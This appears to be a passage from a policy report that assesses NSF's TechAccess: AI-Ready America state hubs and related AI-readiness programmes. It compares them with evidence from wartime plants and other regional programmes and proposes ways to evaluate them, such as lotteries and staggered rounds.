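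Other evidence on a minimum size is divided. The counties that got large wartime plants were still about 20 per cent more populous at the end of the century, though many of the plants had closed. That looks like the permanent shift the big push argument predicts. But Kline and Moretti found no sign of a threshold, and neither did the Census Bureau paper on subsidised plants. A planner can reasonably expect small effects from a small programme, but shouldn't promise that a large one will make growth self-sustaining.

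Lasting gains do not require long-running subsidies. The government built the wartime plants within a few years, and the gains lasted for decades. Garin and Rothbaum checked whether later military spending explained this. Ammunition plants kept receiving defence contracts during the Cold War, while factories sold to private companies did not, yet both raised local men's earnings by similar amounts. Both kinds of plant stayed in use. The TVA's farm gains disappeared despite two decades of heavy subsidy. An AI programme that pays for software licences for three years may have little lasting effect if firms stop using the software when they have to pay for it themselves.

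A programme also has to suit the people who live in the place. The wartime plants often brought industries that had barely existed in the county, so a region did not need an existing cluster to benefit. But the plants could hire local people with little training, and men from the poorest families gained most. The million-dollar plants helped existing factories most when the two used similar workers and technology. In Kenya the AI adviser helped owners who already ran their businesses well.

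The evidence for fit is more consistent than the evidence for scale or duration, since it also appears in the studies of computers and broadband. But it still comes from comparing programmes from different periods, and no study has varied scale, duration and fit separately in otherwise similar places. The wartime plants are the strongest case of a programme raising the pay of people who already lived in a lagging place. They did it with factory jobs that needed little schooling, which few AI programmes offer.

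## What AI-readiness programmes do and how the evidence bears on them

AI-readiness programmes cost much less than dams or bomber plants because they mostly pay for advice, courses and meetings. The main American example is TechAccess: AI-Ready America. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it in March 2026 with the Departments of Labor and Agriculture and the Small Business Administration.

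### What a hub does for its state

The call for proposals, NSF's *TechAccess* (2026), offers up to 56 grants, one for each state, the District of Columbia and each territory. Each grant pays a "coordination hub" $1 million a year for three years. A hub can get a fourth year if it shows a compelling need while it winds down or finds other money. It has five duties:

- to keep a public inventory of the state's AI courses, equipment and support services
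- to write a strategic plan for AI readiness and track progress against it
- to help small businesses, local governments and other organisations install and use AI
- to coordinate AI training across schools, colleges, employers and job centres
- to bring together people in the industries that matter most to the state, such as farming, energy or health care

A hub mostly organises other people's work. NSF does not want it to teach courses itself, and for practical help it should use existing networks where it can, such as the farm extension service and the government-backed centres that advise small businesses. Where these networks fall short, a hub may recruit an "AI Deployment Corps", a roster of qualified people who set up AI for local organisations.

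NSF defines AI-readiness as people's ability to understand AI, apply it and create with it. Brookings scores regions on factors such as patents, graduates and start-ups. A state could therefore teach every adult to use AI well and still score poorly on Brookings' measures.

One organisation, the national lead, will support the hubs and pass on what works. NSF expects to pay it up to $5 million a year for up to five years. A third part of the programme, the Catalyst competitions, will fund trials of new approaches, and NSF expects to spend $5 million to $10 million on each.

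NSF planned to choose ten hubs in the first round, 20 in the second and the rest in the third. First-round proposals were due on 16 July 2026, and second-round letters of intent are due on 15 December. NSF does not appear to have named the first-round winners by early December, so teams preparing for the second round have no successful bids to learn from.

### The same grant for California and Wyoming

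Every hub gets the same sum, whatever the size or income of its state. The table uses approximate recent populations:

| State | Residents | Grant per resident per year | Grant per resident over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 590,000 | $1.69 | $5.08 |
| Mississippi | 2.9 million | $0.34 | $1.03 |
| Utah | 3.5 million | $0.29 | $0.86 |
| California | 39.4 million | $0.03 | $0.08 |

The programme favours small states, giving Wyoming about 67 times as much per resident as California, but it does not favour lagging states. Utah and Mississippi receive nearly the same amount per resident, although Utah had the highest Claude use of any state in Anthropic's figures and Mississippi had the lowest that Brookings reported.

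Greater need does not help a state get its hub sooner, either. Reviewers judge a bid by its plan, its partners' ability to work across the whole state, its grasp of what the state already does, its milestones and its prospects of raising more money. A state with a strong university, an active technology council and generous local companies should do well on most of these. The criteria may also affect whether a state gets a hub at all, since NSF promises only "up to" 56.

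A state hub also has to serve very different places. In slides for applicants, NSF (2026) ruled out hubs that cover several states and advised against concentrating on a single topic. California's hub will therefore have to write one plan for both San Francisco and Bakersfield. Neighbouring poor states cannot share a hub, even if they have similar farms and factories.

Brookings' tiers imply different priorities for each group of metropolitan areas. Most of the 79 Nascent Adopters, which have few researchers, would probably gain more from training and help for local firms than from a new laboratory. An Emerging Center is strong on two of talent, innovation and adoption, and could spend its money on the third. The 43 areas that lag on several measures may need better basic schooling and management before AI advice does much good. A hub could use its strategic plan to set different priorities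 for areas within its state, though NSF does not require it to put more money into the weaker ones.

If NSF had instead divided the $168 million for three years of hubs among ten lagging states, each would have received $16.8 million. This larger grant would still have been only about $5.80 a resident in a state the size of Mississippi, around a fiftieth of the spending per head in the lowest quarter of counties with large wartime plants.

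### Computing for scientists and other programmes

A second NSF programme supports research by funding shared computing for scientists and students. In *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), NSF invites proposals from groups of universities, companies, charities and state governments. It expects to make about ten awards in every yearly competition, each typically worth $4 million to $12 million over five years, and has about $100 million available. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026.

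NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and the training of lecturers, but not for computers or cloud services. Each group raises the rest of the money itself. Applicants must show that they have the computing resources or are acquiring them, and awards rise with the number of students and scientists. Both rules help places that already have research universities and donors.

NSF reduces this advantage a little. Applicants must explain how they will include smaller institutions and community colleges, and a state that needs more time can apply for a planning grant. States can also bid together, which the AI-Ready America hubs cannot do. NSF says NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Dell and others intend to support participating groups, but their support may be more useful to a university that already has technicians and a suitable building.

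NSF has also expanded its Regional Innovation Engines, awarding 12 more to teams across 20 states. The full funding for one Engine from the first group would nearly pay for hubs across the whole country for three years.

Britain's AI Growth Zones are more openly intended for weaker places. In January 2025 the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan proposed zones where companies building data centres would get faster planning decisions and better access to electricity, and suggested putting them in post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland. The first zone was at Culham in prosperous Oxfordshire, but the government later added one in north-east England, where pay is lower. Spare electricity is a reasonable basis for choosing a data centre site, but it is a poor guide to whether residents will earn more, because a finished data centre, unlike the American wartime plants, needs few staff.

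### Which mechanism each part depends on

These programmes combine several ways of raising a region's income, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

| Part of a programme | How it could raise local pay | Evidence from earlier technologies and programmes |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy and training | AI makes the workers' new skills more valuable | Strong for college graduates, weak for short courses |
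| Help with installing AI | Local firms produce more | Encouraging for intensive advice, mixed for light advice |
| Sector meetings and strategic plans | Firms learn from each other | Suggestive, and about jobs more than pay |
| Inventory of courses and services | People find help sooner | No direct evidence |
| Research computing and Engines | Researchers produce more near others in their field | Weak on the size of the effect, and about patents more than pay |

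The case for training relies on skill complementarity, but the workers who gained most from PCs and the internet usually had four years of college. A one-day chatbot course teaches far less than that, and Kalyani and colleagues found little evidence that training can replace a degree.

If NSF achieves its goal of making all Americans AI-literate, the skill will also stop being scarce, and in Autor and colleagues' account extra pay depends on scarcity. Output may still rise, but the gain could go to employers, or to customers through lower prices. People who never learn the skill may then earn less than before, which is a good reason to offer the training widely even if it brings no extra pay.

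Training could nevertheless pay for itself without noticeably changing a region's income. Suppose a hub's work leads 20,000 people to gain new skills in a state with a million workers, all on $50,000 a year. If each earned the extra 2.2 per cent that Koll and colleagues found in adverts for such skills, they would gain $22 million a year in total. That is about seven times the hub's three-year grant, but it would raise the state's average pay by only 0.04 per cent. The example is generous, because some of the premium probably reflects other traits of the people who already have new skills, and because it leaves out the cost of the courses, which other organisations would bear.

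The evidence is stronger for helping firms install AI, because this resembles the extension services and consulting that improved farms and factories. The number of firms a hub can reach depends on how much help each one needs. If a hub spent its whole grant on advisers who cost $125,000 each with overheads, it could employ eight. If each adviser worked about 1,600 hours a year and each firm needed 40 hours, they could help 320 firms a year, or about one in 190 in a state with 60,000 small firms.

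Forty hours may not be enough, since the consultants who raised productivity in the Indian textile factories spent months there. At ten weeks per firm, the eight advisers could help only 32 firms a year. Lighter help might reach more firms but leave struggling owners worse off, as the AI adviser in Kenya did. A human adviser who helps a firm choose one useful project and stays until it works could avoid this. NSF's plan for "hands-on" support allows for such advisers, but the first performance measure a hub must report is the number of people trained, which encourages hubs to reach many people briefly.

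Sector meetings depend on firms learning from one another. Silicon Valley's firms had stronger reasons to share what they knew than an invitation from a hub, including the terms of Pentagon contracts. A hub has no large contracts to attach such terms to, but a state government that buys AI for its own offices could require the supplier to publish what it learned. The meetings also need to cover industries the state already has, so a farming state would do better to start with farm machinery and crop advice than with software companies.

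The inventory is probably the weakest of the five duties, though also one of the cheapest. A list of courses helps people who already want a course, and they can increasingly find one by asking a chatbot. The inventory would be more useful to the hub itself if it showed which counties had no training or advice.

The infrastructure hubs and Engines rely on the benefits of clustering, and Moretti's estimate of those benefits is the part of the evidence that has weakened most. Better computing could still help scientists where they already work. Because this wouldn't require attracting researchers from elsewhere, it would avoid the conflict between spreading innovation across regions and maximising the total. It would do much less for local pay unless nearby firms hired the students or used the research.

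### Whether to concentrate on lagging places

The most persuasive reason for giving lagging places more is that delay costs them output. If existing AI tools would raise output by 1 per cent in a state that produces $150 billion a year, each year of delay costs $1.5 billion. The hub's $3 million grant equals about 18 hours of that loss, so it would be worth spending even if it brought the gains forward by only a few days. Such delays seem likely to be longest where incomes are lowest, since jobs tied to earlier technologies took decades to spread and poorer states use AI less.

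However, that calculation assumes that firms in a lagging state would gain as much as firms elsewhere. Some firms adopt a tool late because it is worth less to them, as PCs were in places with few skilled workers. If Mississippi uses less AI mainly because it has fewer programmers, as Anthropic's figures suggest, a hub that persuaded other workers to use AI as much as programmers do would waste their time. The case for targeting is strongest where firms have an identifiable use for AI and lack only advice, money or a trained employee.

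Sceptics can reply that no programme is needed because AI tools spread on their own. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, and differences between states in Claude use shrank quickly in late 2025. A hub that taught people to write emails with AI might take credit for a skill they would have learned within a year anyway.

This is a good argument against paying for basic chatbot lessons, but a weaker one against helping businesses change how they run. Connecting an AI system to a clinic's records or a factory's stock control requires someone who understands both. Wage gains from the internet were also associated with projects like these rather than with email. A programme can respond to the sceptics by helping only with the difficult uses.

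Another objection is that trained people leave. If a woman in Mississippi learns to build AI systems and takes a job in Texas, Mississippi has paid for a skill that Texas uses. But most people do not move often. Even at the highest yearly rate of moving between counties since 2008, only about 18 of every 100 trainees would have left their county after five years, and some of those would still be in the same state. The loss would be larger among the most skilled.

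How much it matters that trainees move away depends on whom the programme is for. A federal agency has good reason to count the gains of a trainee who moves to Texas, but the governor of the state she left may not. A state worried about losing people could train those who already have jobs, homes and families there, such as nurses or bookkeepers. It could also spend more on helping firms, since a business that reorganises its work around AI keeps most of the benefit when one employee leaves.

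The objection that the grants are small is harder to answer. A hub's defenders can say that $1 million a year is enough to redirect far larger budgets, because extension services, job centres and colleges already have staff in many places. Paying for coordination could work if those staff are willing to teach AI but do not know what to teach. But the hours they spend on AI will come out of other work, and a struggling farm may gain more from an adviser's visit about soil than from one about chatbots. If the staff are already busy, coordination cannot replace the money to hire more.

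On balance, the evidence supports modest extra help for lagging places, concentrated on firms that can name a problem AI would solve and on workers likely to stay. The evidence for equal grants to every state is weaker. A simple change would be to keep a small basic grant for every state and divide the rest according to employment and local firms' use of AI. Some of the extra money would have to pay for staff to write bids and run projects, because the states with the least capacity would otherwise find it hardest to spend their grants.

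### How to find out whether the hubs work

NSF requires hubs to report the number of people trained, organisations assisted and meetings held, and the hours or dollars saved by using AI. Most of these measure activity, so a hub that trained 5,000 people would report the same number whether they learned a great deal or already knew the material.

Hours saved are closer to an outcome, but they do not show who gains. Suppose AI saves a bookkeeper ten hours a week. Her employer might use the time to take on new clients and raise her pay, or might cut her hours by a quarter. The hub would report the same saving in both cases. Evaluators would need to know her pay and hours before the project and for several years after it, ideally from tax or payroll records rather than the hub's or the employer's memory.

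Because of sorting, average local pay is a poor measure too. It would fall if a hub's best trainees moved away, although those trainees would be better off. Evaluators can avoid this problem by listing residents before the hub opens and tracking them wherever they move, as Garin and Rothbaum did for the wartime plants. They should report results separately for workers without degrees and allow for rents.

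All of this requires a baseline, measured before the hubs start. NSF says in its slides that the first group of hubs will help to define AI readiness for the country. This is sensible in some ways, because the hubs know their states, but they also have a reason to favour a definition based on things they can easily improve. NSF could avoid this by settling on a few measures before the grants begin, such as the share of small firms that use AI in their main work, the pay of workers without degrees and the share of adults in jobs.

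Because states get hubs in three rounds, researchers can compare how much AI use changes in the first ten states with how much it changes in the states still waiting. If firms' use rises by 12 percentage points in states with hubs and by 8 in those without, the difference is 4 points. The waiting states show roughly what would have happened without the hubs, including the effects of better AI models, which reach every state at the same time.

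But NSF chooses the best proposals first, so the first ten states will probably differ from the rest. Suppose that before any hub opened, AI use was rising by 10 points a year in the states that later won and by 7 in the others. The winners were already pulling ahead by 3 points a year, so only 1 of the 4 points could be due to the hubs. An evaluator who ignored the earlier trend would make the programme look four times as effective as it was. The evaluator could also underestimate the effect, if the winners already use a lot of AI and the other states are catching up.

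Universities also choose when to apply. The rules allow one proposal per institution, which Northwestern University, in *Limited Submission from NSF*, interprets as one across all three rounds, so it asked its researchers which round they preferred. Teams that are ready early will tend to apply early. Even if NSF picked at random among the first-round proposals, the winners could be compared fairly only with the losers in that round, not with states whose institutions had waited.

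A lottery among good proposals would help researchers measure the programme's effect. NSF could reject any proposals that fell below its standard, draw the winners from the rest, and move the losers to the next round. This would delay some excellent bids by a few months, but no state would lose its hub. Without a lottery, researchers could compare states that narrowly won with states that narrowly lost, as they have done with large factories, but with only ten winners there would be very few near-misses to study.

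The rounds are also too close together to show much about pay. Full proposals are due in July 2026, January 2027 and July 2027, so if NSF takes equally long over each round, the last hubs will start only about a year after the first. After that, no state will be without a hub. A year may be long enough to see whether more firms have adopted AI, but the pay gains from earlier technologies took longer to appear. Two or three years between rounds would make a much better test, though some states would have to wait longer for their hubs.

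Even a perfect lottery would struggle with so few states. Suppose the yearly rise in firms' AI use varies between states by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the hubs. If ten states have hubs and 46 places do not, the standard error of the difference is:

3 × √(1/10 + 1/46) = 1.05 percentage points

The hubs would have to raise use by about 2 percentage points in a year before researchers could reliably tell the effect from chance. The eight advisers in the earlier example could change the behaviour of at most 320 of the 60,000 firms, or about half a percentage point, so researchers would probably detect no effect even if all 320 benefited.

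Hubs can test their services much more precisely by running lotteries within each state. If 600 firms ask for help and a hub has room for 300, it can draw names and help the others a year or two later. Researchers could then compare sales, jobs and pay in the two groups, and pool results from several states. Hubs could also vary the help, giving some firms 40 hours and others ten weeks, to learn whether intensive advice is worth its cost. The Catalyst competitions suit this well because NSF designed them to try out new approaches, and it could make a lottery a condition of the award. Researchers should report results separately for firms that were struggling before they applied, since an average gain could hide losses among them like those seen in Kenya.
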